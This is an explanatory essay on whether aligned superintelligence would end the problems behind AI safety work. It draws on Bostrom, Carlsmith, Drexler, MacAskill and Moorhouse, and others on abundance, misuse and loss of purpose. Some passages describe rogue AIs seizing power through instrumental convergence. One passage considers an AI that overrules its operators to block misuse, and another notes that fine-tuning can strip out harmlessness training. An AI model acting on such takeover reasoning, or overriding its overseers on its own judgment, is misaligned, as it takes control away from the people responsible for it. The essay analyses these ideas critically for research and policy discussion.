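# Whether aligned superintelligence would end the problems behind AI safety work or create new ones

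## What a solved world is and what AI safety work tries to prevent

AI safety is the field of research and policy aimed at keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing great harm. Much of it concerns superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every cognitive task. The central technical problem is alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue what their designers or users intend, without loss of human control. Most writing on alignment is about whether anyone can achieve it. A smaller literature is about what would follow if people did achieve it, superintelligent machines made the world rich, and nobody needed to make an effort to get anything practical done. The questions are whether the problems that made people worry about AI would then be gone, and whether such a world would have troubles of its own, such as boredom or a loss of purpose.

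Nobody has built a superintelligence or shown how to align one. But assuming that alignment is solved makes it easier to see which dangers come from machines that escape control and which have other causes.

### Four ways to lose the future

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, a 2013 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the field's broadest account of what there is to prevent. It defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. The second half makes the definition much wider, because a catastrophe could destroy that potential without killing anyone. The size of such a catastrophe depends on how much of a good future it rules out.

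To explain why that loss is so large, Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit saw the biggest gap between the two wars, because only the second ends the rest of history. Most people see it between peace and the first war. Parfit's reasoning gives future lives the same weight as present ones, which not everyone accepts. Bostrom argues that other ethical outlooks also give reasons to avoid existential catastrophe, though he grants that they may differ considerably on how much priority this deserves.

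He then sorts the catastrophes into four classes by how they relate to technological maturity, the state in which a civilisation has developed nearly all physically possible capabilities.

Human extinction means that humanity dies out before it reaches maturity. "Humanity" here includes any intelligent life that originates on Earth, so people who re-engineered themselves into a different species would not count as extinct. Bostrom lists machine intelligence as a possible cause, along with advanced biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology.

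In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, collapse and recover in an endless cycle, or level off. Bostrom's example of levelling off is a stable world regime that blocks further technology. He thinks the present speed of change makes levelling off look less imminent, and that any such pattern is harder to sustain over longer periods.

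Flawed realisation is the class that matters most for a rich future. Humanity reaches maturity but captures only a small part of the value it could have had, and nobody can correct this afterwards. One example is a world in which machines without conscious experience have replaced biological minds, so there is enormous wealth but arguably nobody to enjoy it. In a milder version, there are plenty of conscious minds, but all are much less happy than they might have been. Bostrom also includes futures that start well but are bound to decay, for instance because humanity has split into rival factions that waste resources competing with each other.

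Subsequent ruination, the last class, covers a civilisation that reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them. Bostrom thinks this is unlikely. A civilisation spread across many worlds would survive a disaster on any one of them, and it would have superintelligent advice and few dangerous technologies left to discover. The main remaining threat might be hostile outsiders, such as extraterrestrials.

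Machines that escaped human control could cause extinction, and presumably also a flawed realisation if whatever took over cared for nothing of value. But the regime that blocks technology, the unconscious successors and the rival factions could all arise without such an escape. Bostrom also describes a case in which control is perfect. A fully reliable genie offers humanity any future it wishes for, and everyone agrees on the wish. People could still pick a future that looks best when they choose it but is in fact dismal.

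That last danger is hard to guard against because deciding whether a wealthy world is badly flawed requires a judgement about what is worth having, whereas whether humanity has died out or stopped short of maturity is a matter of fact. People could command a perfectly obedient machine for centuries while being wrong about what is worth having.

### What solving alignment would deliver

People use the word "alignment" loosely, and a lot depends on what they would count as solving it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, offers a definition with four conditions:

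- **Safety:** avoiding a loss of control, the scenario in which AIs seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, humans fail to correct this, and the rogue AIs end up as the dominant actors on the planet.
- **Benefits:** gaining access to the main good things that superintelligence could do, such as curing diseases and ending poverty.
- **Creation:** building superintelligent AI agents.
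- **Elicitation:** becoming able to draw out those agents' main beneficial capabilities safely, at the level they would reach if they were trying their best to do the task in the desired way.

The last two conditions distinguish solving the problem from other ways of not failing at it. A civilisation that never builds superintelligent agents has, in Carlsmith's terms, avoided the problem. One that builds them but can trust them only with a narrow job, such as mathematical research under tight restrictions, has handled it. Either might still get the benefits in another way, such as through narrower AI systems or enhanced human minds. Carlsmith would also accept safety without the benefits if necessary, and calls that outcome a "costly non-failure".

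The second condition requires only that some humans have "access" to superintelligence, meaning that they could use it well, whether or not they do. It holds even if they could have cured cancer with it and chose not to, or if a totalitarian regime has it and uses it mostly for bad ends. Carlsmith's notion of going rogue is similarly narrow. If a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world and the AI tries to do so, it has not gone rogue, because its makers intended that.

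Solving alignment in Carlsmith's sense would not prevent all the outcomes in Bostrom's four classes. Humanity could solve it and still die at the cult's command, live forever under rulers who forbid change, or build something rich but worthless. Carlsmith acknowledges that solving the problem in his sense is not enough. It does not even guarantee lasting control, because one developer could meet all four conditions while a rogue AI is already loose elsewhere or a careless rival is about to release one.

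Carlsmith sets the bar there because stricter standards would require permanent safety, or AIs that fully share the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection, and he doubts that anyone today should try to settle the whole future in advance. He mainly wants superintelligence to help with the transition to a world of advanced AI, including designing the next systems safely, improving coordination between the parties involved, and thinking through hard ethical choices. This is probably the best argument that alignment would also solve many other problems, since a safe and very capable adviser could work on the problems of politics and value that alignment leaves open. But the argument assumes that whoever controls the AI will ask for that advice and act on it, which the four conditions don't guarantee.

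### Bostrom's ladder of utopias

Bostrom's later book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), starts from the much more generous assumption that people develop superintelligence safely and ethically and use its powers well. He asks what the point of human life would be after that. He calls the result a solved world, where mature technology and good governance have solved the practical problems.

Bostrom orders utopias by how much they take away. Smith's *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a review on the *Times of Israel* blogs, lists five stages, and Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life*, an article based on an interview with Bostrom, gives the upper four in the same order. Brushing one's teeth is a good test case for all five. Bostrom uses it in *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, as an example of the small necessities that give a day its structure.

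The lowest level is a utopia of governance and culture, in which people run society better with much the same resources as before. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* calls such utopias "shallow" and describes them as still having scarcity and sickness, but with a government that distributes things fairly and good free health care for everyone.

The post-scarcity utopia comes next. It has abundant resources, including enough clinics and toothbrushes for the whole world, but Smith explains that people still have to work to put them to use, for example by staffing the clinics.

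In a post-work utopia, machines do the work and nobody needs to sell their labour. People may still not have everything they want. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom imagines two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world, which economic growth can't give to both. Human work ends because AI does nearly every job better and more cheaply, leaving no demand for people to do it. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), he names priests, prostitutes and politicians as possible exceptions, because their customers might insist on a human being. People freed from work would also still have chores. Bill Gates, as Smith remarks, doesn't need a salary, but he still has to brush his teeth.

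The fourth rung is a post-instrumental utopia, where human effort is not needed as a means to anything because machines achieve every practical end better. Even brushing one's teeth becomes unnecessary. *Deep Utopia* (Hammerton, 2024), a philosopher's review of Bostrom's book of the same title, gives two more of Bostrom's examples: tiny robots that condition the body during sleep, making exercise unnecessary, and AI-directed brain editing that puts new knowledge straight into the mind, making study unnecessary. Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and this further condition "deep redundancy". Someone who retires still needs to make an effort to get fit or learn Italian, but under deep redundancy technology could provide either result without that effort. Bostrom offers replies to the resulting worry about purpose, including goals that people set for themselves, as they do in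 games.

The highest level is the plastic utopia, where people can change their own bodies, feelings, abilities and desires at will. To extend the example, a woman in a plastic world could have teeth of any material she liked, or none, and decide how she felt about them. If she missed brushing, she could remove the feeling or give herself a delight in brushing that no human has ever had. In Bi's account, Bostrom goes through the steps for downloading a single skill. A machine would have to read how the brain's synapses are currently set, interpret what they encode, and calculate a change that adds the skill without damaging other memories or altering the personality too much. Then it would have to physically alter each synapse. Bostrom thinks this would take mature superintelligence.

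Bostrom is right to treat the solved world and the plastic world as separate ideas, because they raise different questions. If human nature stayed as it is, evidence about people today would help answer whether people with nothing to do would be miserable. In a plastic world, where people can edit their feelings, they wouldn't have to be miserable. The harder question is then whether editing their feelings would be a mistake, which no survey of retired people or lottery winners can settle.

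The rungs are in conceptual order, and a society need not reach the first before the third. A badly governed country, for example, could automate all its labour. Estimates of timing also differ. Cuthbertson puts the post-instrumental future anywhere from years to millennia away, while Bostrom says in the Clearer Thinking interview that it might come fairly soon after the arrival of machine intelligence, if things go well. He thinks one could in principle get there without advanced AI, by writing a separate program for every task in the economy, though this would be far more laborious.

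### Two questions about success

Carlsmith and Bostrom, then, start from very different kinds of success. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom names three problems that stand between us and a solved world: alignment; governance, which includes stopping people from using well-aligned AI for war or oppression; and the ethics of digital minds, which means working out which AI systems have morally important interests and making sure people treat them accordingly. Carlsmith shares the last concern and worries that his own work on control could help people mistreat such systems. Bostrom's book sets all three problems aside to ask what comes after them. A cheerful account of life in a solved world is therefore no evidence that alignment leads there, and someone could find the account convincing while still expecting aligned superintelligence to end in tyranny.

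Readers may also reasonably wonder whether these problems deserve attention yet. Hammerton reports Bostrom's answer that civilisation seems to be nearing a point at which it will make large choices about what kind of future it wants, and that it should prepare for them. Hammerton thinks this a good answer but complains that the book never returns to it, so many readers may remain unpersuaded. Bostrom's 2013 paper partly supports this doubt, because in it he held that people now can do nothing about what happens after technological maturity except make sure that humanity reaches it in good shape. The two positions are compatible if some features of the later world get fixed early and then last, a possibility known as lock-in. If nothing gets fixed early, it would be sensible to leave these problems to wiser, better-advised successors.

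Whether success would end the need for safety work is really two questions. The first is whether success would remove the current reasons for doing the work. Answering it requires finding the cause of each danger, because abundance will only end dangers sustained by scarcity, and alignment will only end those that came from machines doing what nobody intended. The second is whether success would create new reasons. These might come from conditions that few people have lived with so far, such as never being needed or being able to rewrite one's own wishes. The two questions can have different answers, since a solved world might be free of every danger that safety researchers now study and still go wrong because nothing in it was difficult any more.

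## Which problems abundance would remove and which it would leave

A few problems come up repeatedly in arguments about how advanced AI will turn out. The table below gives the cause of each and a verdict on whether abundance would remove it, assuming that alignment succeeds and wealth then grows enormously.

| Problem | What keeps it going | Would aligned superintelligence remove it? |
|---|---|---|
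| Uncontrolled AI | AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended | Yes, by definition, but only for the aligned systems |
| Disease | People lack treatments or access to them | Probably |
| Poverty | There is too little wealth, or a few people hold most of it | Probably, if the owners give up a small share |
| War over resources | One side's gain is the other side's loss | Probably, if extra wealth matters less and less to those who could fight |
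| Misuse | People with harmful aims get hold of powerful tools | No, and it could make things worse |
| Status rivalry | Only one person can be first | No |
| Moral error | People are wrong about what is worth having | Not by itself |

### Uncontrolled AI, disease and poverty

Loss of control is the only problem here that alignment removes by definition. People usually expect an AI to seize power because of instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as power and resources, help with almost any goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, find this reasoning credible, though not yet established. A system far more capable than people could probably take over easily, and it would gain a lot by doing so whatever its goal. An AI that shares its designers' goals lacks that motive, because disempowering them would defeat its own purpose. Abundance would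 not remove the motive, because an AI whose goal has no limit in time or space, such as maximising pleasure, would have a use for even a thousand times the resources. The danger would also remain if anyone built an AI without aligning it.

Disease persists largely because people lack knowledge and the means to apply it. Superintelligence could supply both, though it might take a while. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, but with a smaller speed-up in research that depends on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

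Poverty depends on both how much wealth there is and who has it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a century of progress would more than double average incomes, and that robot labour could then raise them much further, perhaps until each person has thousands of AI and robot assistants. In an economy 1,000 times the size of today's, one-thousandth of output would equal everything the world now produces, so the owners of that output could end poverty at a cost they would hardly notice. They would still have to choose to do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that only a few people could end up with the gains, or that entrenched interests could push governments to limit the gains.

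O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, are more pessimistic. They point out that billions of people can't meet their essential needs in today's economy, and they argue that AI developed in a system that aims at endless growth is unlikely to serve human wellbeing. They also expect a rebound effect. When a factory becomes more efficient, its owners tend to use the savings to produce more, so environmental damage could rise even as technology gets cleaner. Their remedies include a wealth tax, a universal basic income and caps on resource use. Their evidence comes from an economy in which ending poverty would cost the rich a noticeable amount, so it may not apply to an economy a thousand times larger. But it is still a good reason to doubt that wealth spreads unless someone arranges it.

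### Why a much larger total makes peace pay

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that growth on this scale would also remove much of the reason to fight over resources. He presented the idea in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and developed it in a 2024 essay with the same title. In economics, a change is Pareto-preferred if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Drexler's "Paretotopia" is a set of futures in which almost everyone is much better off than today.

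Suppose two rivals hold 50 units of resources each. If the total is fixed, whatever one gains the other loses. If the total is about to grow by half, to 150, both could come out ahead, but a rival who grabs 90 per cent of the new total leaves the other with 15, so each has good reason to fear the other. If the total is about to grow 1,000-fold, to 100,000, even that grossly unfair split would make the loser rich, leaving it with 10,000 units, 200 times what it started with.

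The weaker side might therefore accept a bad deal. Drexler uses logarithmic utility, on which every doubling of resources adds the same value, to explain why the stronger side might not bother to seize more than its fair share. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is then worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. A fair share of a 1,000-fold expansion brings about ten doublings, and seizing the other half adds only one more.

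Suppose peace brings each side 1,000-fold growth, while a fight would give the winner twice as much as peace and the loser no growth. Let *p* be the chance of losing the fight, and set each side's present resources at 1. Peace is then worth ln 1,000, while the fight is worth (1 − *p*) × ln 2,000 + *p* × ln 1. ln 1 is zero, so the two are equal when *p* = ln 2 / ln 2,000, or about 9 per cent. If the risk of losing is higher than that, peace is the better choice, even though winning would double a side's share. A war that also killed people or destroyed what they already had would lower the tolerable risk.

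With linear utility, each extra unit is worth as much as the last. Peace is worth 1,000, the fight is worth (1 − *p*) × 2,000 + *p* × 1, and the break-even risk is 1,000/1,999, or about 50 per cent. Such a person would risk the whole expansion on a coin toss. Further growth wouldn't change their mind, because the break-even risk stays above 50 per cent however large the prize.

The argument therefore depends on diminishing returns, and most of the pacifying effect comes from the first few orders of magnitude of growth. With logarithmic utility, the break-even risk is 63 per cent if peace would bring 50 per cent growth, 9 per cent if it would bring 1,000-fold growth, and about 5 per cent if it would bring million-fold growth.

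It also matters when the parties decide. Drexler stresses that they must face what is in effect a single decision covering the whole expansion. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year may see little difference between a future income of $100 million and one of $200 million. But once both sides have secured their fortunes, logarithmic utility makes another doubling worth as much as it ever was. A fight that would double the winner's wealth and halve the loser's would then be worth a 50 per cent risk, as it would be today. In this model, wealth alone doesn't make people peaceful, and they avoid fighting because they might lose the growth still to come.

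MacAskill and Moorhouse cite some empirical evidence that rising incomes make war less likely and lead societies to spend more on safety. Their explanation is that most people become more anxious to avoid catastrophic losses as they get richer, which means that their utility from income levels off faster than a logarithm. This is encouraging, though the incomes in these studies rose at ordinary historical speeds.

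### Who would still fight

Ordinary consumers probably have diminishing returns, since a ten-thousandth house adds little to anyone's life. The worry is about people or AI systems that could always use more resources, such as a movement that wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with the kind of life it values. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of proposals on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the reply that such actors would still rather trade than fight, and that everyone else could restrain them while they were few. The reply seems partly right, but trade works only while there are spare resources, as noted in the survey. Eventually an actor with unlimited aims will want the resources other people are using, including the space they live in.

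*Moral public goods are a big deal*, published by the research organisation Forethought, gives an example in which people with linear values do cooperate. A million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can use to run simulations of themselves or to create something that everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as the shared good, and other people's simulations hardly at all. If they all agree to create the shared good, each gets a million galaxies' worth of it, and so ends up a thousand times better off by their own standards than if everyone had run simulations of themselves.

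This trade shows that cooperation doesn't require diminishing returns, but it isn't enough to support the argument for peace. On the same numbers, a person who seized all million galaxies and filled them with simulations of themselves would do a thousand times better than by trading, so the trade is attractive only to people who can't hope to conquer the rest.

Not all wars are about resources. Drexler thinks competition for land underlies many conflicts over religion, ethnicity and grievance, but that these conflicts would persist even if the competition vanished. Some prizes can't be divided or multiplied, such as a site that two religions hold sacred. A lottery is the standard solution, though the *Mapping Positive Visions* survey notes that nobody has explained how to set one up and enforce it in these conditions. The survey's larger concern is the years before abundance arrives. The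 coming growth would restrain only governments that believed in it, and even they might join a "last scramble" for position while power could still be won. That could be the most dangerous time, and calculating what happens if peace holds doesn't help much with getting through it.

### Rank and ownership stay scarce

In Bostrom's example, two billionaires who both want the world's biggest yacht are competing for a positional good, one whose value depends on having more of it than others. Growth can't relieve this kind of scarcity because it doesn't add top places; if every yacht doubled in length, the same one would still be the biggest.

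In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that when machines make most goods cheaply, scarcity and spending will shift to what he calls the relational sector, where goods and services are valued partly because a person did the work. He attributes this demand to "mimetic" preferences, meaning that people want things because others want them, which gives exclusive goods much of their appeal. Even a physically identical machine-made copy might therefore not satisfy the buyer.

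In *At least you're likable*, a response to Imas, Willemyns considers "Nosedive", a television drama in which everyone competes in a single ranking. She doubts that a world where human presence is the scarce good must look like that. People might instead have many separate fields, each with its own stars. This would probably make rivalry easier to live with, since far more people could be good at something their neighbours admired. Rivalry would continue, though, because each field would still have a bottom half and some fields would carry more prestige than others.

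How bad differences in rank would be under abundance depends on what rank brings. In Drexler's 2018 talk, the billionaires of an abundant world keep their rank and build starships, while the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. That gap is compatible with everyone being rich and safe. Drexler is more troubled by people who value power over others, because no amount of wealth can satisfy them unless someone else submits.

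Abundance doesn't settle who owns what, either. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that however abundant things become, they will still be finite, so someone or something has to allocate them. If many parties trade, there will still be prices. In practice the present owners would start with a large advantage, and better bargaining wouldn't necessarily reduce it, because a perfectly efficient trade leaves both sides better off and so tends to preserve the inequality they started with.

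Growth would also create new property to argue over. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a much larger economy would need energy and materials that nobody owns yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, which used a military advantage to expand its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and is still powerful largely because of that land. A country or company with a temporary lead might do the same in space without fighting. Other star systems look comparatively easy to defend, so whoever arrived first might keep them indefinitely.

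### The dilemma of misalignment and misuse

Someone who wants to dominate other people needs an AI that will reliably carry out a long plan, and an AI with its own agenda won't do that. This is why Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think progress on alignment could make it less likely that misaligned AI disempowers everyone, but more likely that someone uses aligned AI to disempower everyone else. The AI they discuss surpasses humans in virtually every cognitive capacity, so whoever commands it could have more power than any earlier technology has given anyone.

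They describe the dilemma as a trade-off that depends on which methods people use, rather than claiming it is inescapable, and they argue that several current methods make misuse easier. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate an AI model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. The method works for any set of preferences, including malicious ones, and a tiny amount of further training can undo earlier training in harmlessness. They admit that they examine only a few techniques and that any conclusion about future AI is speculative. But their central claim is hard to deny, because a tyrant could do little with an AI that nobody can steer.

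One reply is to widen the group whose goals the AI serves. In principle, if the AI gave weight to every being whose interests matter morally, nobody would be left outside the group for it to exploit. But anyone able to retrain the system could narrow the group again. The members would also want incompatible things, so someone would have to decide how to balance their wishes.

Another reply is to align AI only partly. An AI might be aligned enough not to seize power but not steerable enough to serve a conspiracy. Or it might share its controllers' goals at the start but not follow later changes in them, which would make it less useful for a scheme that takes years. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think these options deserve research but carry risks. A system that stops tracking human goals could simply become misaligned, and a partly aligned one could turn out both liable to seize power and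 useful to a conspiracy.

Developers could build an AI that refuses harmful orders. If it were far more capable than the people giving the orders, they would struggle to get round it. However, customers generally want an assistant that does what they ask. Safety researchers often want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct or redirect it, but this also lets the wrong people redirect it. An AI that can overrule its operators has some power over them, which is safe only if it judges well what counts as misuse. Giving it that power brings back some of the trust problem that alignment was supposed to solve.

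The most convincing reply is Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument that slowing down races between developers, requiring outsiders to assess risks before release, and making companies liable for harm would plausibly reduce both takeover and misuse. Misuse depends heavily on who has access to AI, what they want and who is watching them, and governments can influence all of this. But if this reply is right, solving alignment doesn't solve misuse, because somebody also has to build institutions to enforce these measures in a world where advanced AI could make it much easier to concentrate power.

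### Could aligned AI solve whatever is left?

Optimists can reply that superintelligence would also be good at building institutions. A common view among people who expect superintelligence, which MacAskill and Moorhouse describe but reject, is that either alignment fails and humanity loses power permanently, or it succeeds and people use the AI to solve all their other problems.

The view is stronger than it may sound, since many of the remaining problems persist because people can't work out what to do or can't coordinate to do it. For instance, every major country would probably prefer that nobody developed biological weapons, but nobody knows how to verify and enforce a ban. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could make such deals possible. Rival governments could send AI delegates to negotiate using secret information, and the delegates could then report the terms and delete everything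 else. Monitoring systems could check that each side complied without exposing its other secrets.

AI could also improve people's judgement. A system that had made accurate forecasts for years could earn trust on harder questions, and AI advisers with superhuman skill in ethics and policy might spot mistakes that whole societies had missed. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention an experiment in which brief conversations with GPT-4, a model released in 2023, lowered people's confidence in a range of conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. If GPT-4 could do this, a far wiser system might help people correct moral errors too.

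The most ambitious version of the optimist's plan leaves the question of what to aim for to the AI. The *Mapping Positive Visions* survey describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The AI would act only where those wishes strongly agreed. If they didn't, the process is supposed to fail visibly instead of forcing an answer.

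All this assumes that aligned superintelligence arrives in time to help. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some dangers will come first, and that people can make certain agreements, such as those to share power, only before it arrives. That seems right, because a party that has already won has little reason to sign. Human decisions could also lag behind events. They calculate that the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times its historical speed. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that having to decide within 24 hours would probably have led to a much riskier course.

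The plan also depends on people recognising good advice and taking it. They may ignore it out of habit or vested interest, or become suspicious of every argument because they know AI can argue persuasively for anything. Some of that suspicion would be sensible. The *Mapping Positive Visions* survey points out that nobody has a straightforward way to check whether an AI's account of what humanity would want on reflection is correct. Whoever designed the process would also have to decide whose wishes to include, and counting animals or digital minds could change the answer completely.

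Even if people recognised good advice, it would mainly help those who were mistaken or who had failed to reach a deal that suited everyone. It would help much less where people's interests conflict. A dictator who wants to stay in power may understand his situation well, and there may be no argument that shows he would be better off giving it up. An AI that did what he wanted would help him stay. If an AI removed him instead, the world might benefit greatly, but that AI would not be aligned with him, and everyone else would be relying on its judgment.

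## Losing practical purpose when machines do everything better

Even if a society avoids these dangers and reaches the post-instrumental condition safe, rich and well governed, its people would have nothing they need to do, unlike every human so far. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom compares such needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. Having to earn the rent may do the same for a life. He wonders whether people without such needs would just become "contented pleasure blobs", or whether something else could structure their lives.

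### How practical reasons disappear

People do many things partly to get something else. They have a practical reason to do such a thing if they want the result, the activity would produce it, and they have no better way to get it. With superintelligence, people could still want the result and still be able to produce it, but they would have a better way to get it. The only reason left to make an effort would be whatever they valued in the activity itself.

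*The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Arena Magazine's review of Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, describes Bostrom going through ordinary pastimes one by one. He finds that many activities people think of as valuable in themselves have a large practical component, and lose much of their appeal without it.

An AI that knew a shopper's taste and measurements better than she did would find her a better coat than she could find herself, though she might still enjoy looking round the shops. The writer Calum Chace, summarising Bostrom's idea of deep redundancy, adds gardening and antique collecting as examples. Part of a collector's pleasure is spotting something everyone else has missed, which is unlikely once machines have examined everything in the shop.

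The practical reason for exercise is easier to separate from the others. Running keeps the heart healthy and gets people outdoors. If tiny robots kept the heart healthy, only the second reason would remain. People who love running would carry on, while those who run only for their health would gladly stop, so losing a practical reason to do something isn't always bad.

Study would probably keep its practical point for longer. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that people who delegate much of their work to AI still need certain abilities to stay in charge. One is "end-setting", the ability to state and revise one's own goals instead of accepting whatever a machine suggests. It includes noticing when a measure of success has displaced the purpose it was meant to serve. This is a good reason to study while people still have to judge what AI tells them. It no longer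 applies if they can download good judgement too, but until then, as Bostrom tells Bi, the best way to make fine changes to one's own brain will be the traditional one of reading, thinking and talking.

Parenting is the most troubling case because a parent's effort could become harmful as well as unnecessary. According to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left*, Bostrom expects AI to become superhuman at child care. If an AI nanny would raise a child better, every instance of "D.I.Y. parenting" does the child some harm, as Arena Magazine puts his point.

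Bostrom gives a partial answer in the interview with Bi. He argues that an existing relationship between two people is worth continuing, and that a robot that replaced a parent would end it, even if the robot were better at the job and nobody could tell the difference. If he is right, the comparison with the nanny leaves out something the child would lose. But his argument only supports keeping the parent, and a machine could still change the nappies and detect a fever. It is hard to say whether parents and children would be as close if machines did all that, since much of the closeness seems to come from parents doing it themselves.

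Friends could become less useful to each other in the same way. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts Clearer Thinking, says one of his friends still prefers to discuss her problems with him rather than with an AI, but she doesn't feel that way about all her friends. He wonders whether she will prefer the AI next year.

### Feeling purposeful and having a purpose

Bostrom describes a purpose as something worthwhile that a person has to work at over time, using various abilities. Lacking a purpose in this sense and feeling that one's work is pointless need different remedies, since people can have either problem without the other.

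Technology could probably cure the feeling of purposelessness. In his Astral Codex Ten review of Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Scott Alexander notes that people often call an MDMA trip or a mystical vision the most meaningful experience of their lives. Mature brain technology could provide such experiences on demand. At worst, people would then live in perfect bliss and could add a sense of deep significance whenever they wanted. The remaining worry is that they would be wrong to feel that their lives were meaningful.

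The classic discussion of this is in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by the philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagines an experience machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They wouldn't know they were in the tank. Nozick thought people would have reason to refuse, because they want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, whereas someone floating in a tank isn't brave or kind or anything else. And the machine would limit them to a world that people had made.

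Nozick then imagined two more machines. A transformation machine would turn people into whatever kind of person they wanted to be, and a result machine would produce in the real world any result they would have produced. These would answer much of the complaint about the tank, since the person would really be brave and the results would really happen. Nozick still found the machines disturbing because they would live people's lives for them. He suggested that perhaps people want to live their own lives in contact with reality, which no machine can do for them.

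A solved world would have something like the result machine, and a plastic world would have all three. Nozick's thought experiment isn't decisive, because some people may refuse the tank only because they distrust the machine or don't want to leave the life and family they have. But it gives a reason to think that making people feel purposeful wouldn't be enough. Bostrom's question is how much real activity and real purpose could remain when nobody has to do anything.

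### Bostrom's layered answer

The Independent calls Bostrom's answer "five rings of defence" against futility. Alexander describes them as a series of solutions for people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating. Each ring adds something that a critic might find missing from the one before.

Bostrom starts with pleasure, which is enough to answer the fear that a life without struggle would be miserable. He thinks people dismiss pleasure too quickly and might change their minds if they sampled it, and that it could be the most important thing. The usual objection is that a life of nothing but pleasure is no better than the life of a drug addict on a dirty mattress.

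The second layer, which he calls "experience texture", is meant for those who think that pleasure alone is empty. People could take pleasure in beauty, in understanding deep truths or in admiring goodness. Alexander imagines an edited brain that appreciates literature as well as the critic Harold Bloom did, and then one that appreciates art as far beyond Shakespeare as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog. People might eventually run out of interesting things to appreciate, which is a separate problem, but even if they didn't, they would still only be appreciating things rather than doing anything useful themselves.

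Bostrom adds autotelic activity, which people do for its own sake. A machine can't go for a walk on behalf of someone who wants the walk itself. Alexander's example is an old-fashioned British aristocrat who reads the paper, drinks tea, walks the dog and spends the evening with a Jane Austen novel. His life may not be the most exciting, but he is probably happy and nobody accuses him of faking it, even though he has nothing to strive for.

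People can create artificial purpose by adopting a goal for the sake of pursuing it, as golfers do when they decide to get a ball into 18 holes. In a world where machines do everything better, a machine could do this for them at once, so the goal has to include a restriction on how to achieve it.

This is close to how Bernard Suits defined a game in his philosophical dialogue *The Grasshopper* (1978; third edition, 2014). He wrote that playing a game is "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His longer definition includes a "prelusory" goal, which one can describe without mentioning the game, such as the ball being in the hole; rules that forbid more efficient ways of reaching that goal; and players who accept the rules just because this makes the game possible. In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2026), Suits remarks that choosing worse means over better ones is irrational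 anywhere else but seems to be essential in games.

Bernard Suits's definition of a game explains why games could survive when practical activities don't. A machine can achieve the prelusory goal, such as getting the ball into the hole, but it can't win a golfer's round for her, because winning means getting the ball round the course herself within the rules. Her reason for playing never depended on golf clubs being the best way to move a ball. Competitive video game players already seem to accept this, since they keep playing even though computers can beat them comfortably.

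Suits imagined a world like Bostrom's. The philosopher John Danaher explains on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), that anyone there who wants a house only has to think about it, and machines will read the thought and build one. People have nothing left to do but play games, and Suits concludes that playing games is the highest ideal of human existence. He said little about what the games would be like, except that they would be magnificent and very hard.

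Danaher thinks people will need something of this kind. In an earlier post on Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), he argues that the usual laments about losing jobs are misplaced, because many people don't find work very pleasant, but that automation also threatens sources of meaning outside work. In an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he admits that games wouldn't solve any moral problems. Machines would do that and make the great discoveries, but he thinks games could still be valuable.

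In his book *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher goes further and defends a "retreat from reality" into virtual worlds, arguing that much of what people call reality is already virtual. According to Vector's review of the book, he expects such a utopia to preserve human agency, variety, and a meaningful connection to the world outside. If it did, it would avoid much of what is wrong with Nozick's machine. People who meet and compete in a virtual world really do make choices and get to know each other, even if their surroundings are simulated, whereas in Nozick's machine their friends would be simulated too.

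The objection to all this is that the purposes are still fake in a sense, because nobody needs the golf ball to go into the hole. Today many things do need doing, and a life spent on golf might seem trivial next to one spent on any of them.

### A climb that somebody else needs

Bostrom's last layer, sociocultural entanglement, is for people who want purposes they didn't just make up. A person can have a real reason to do something themselves if someone else wants them to do it. In Alexander's example, Anna arranges to be sad unless Ben climbs Everest, using brain technology to enforce the pledge if necessary. Ben cares about Anna, so he now has a practical reason to climb.

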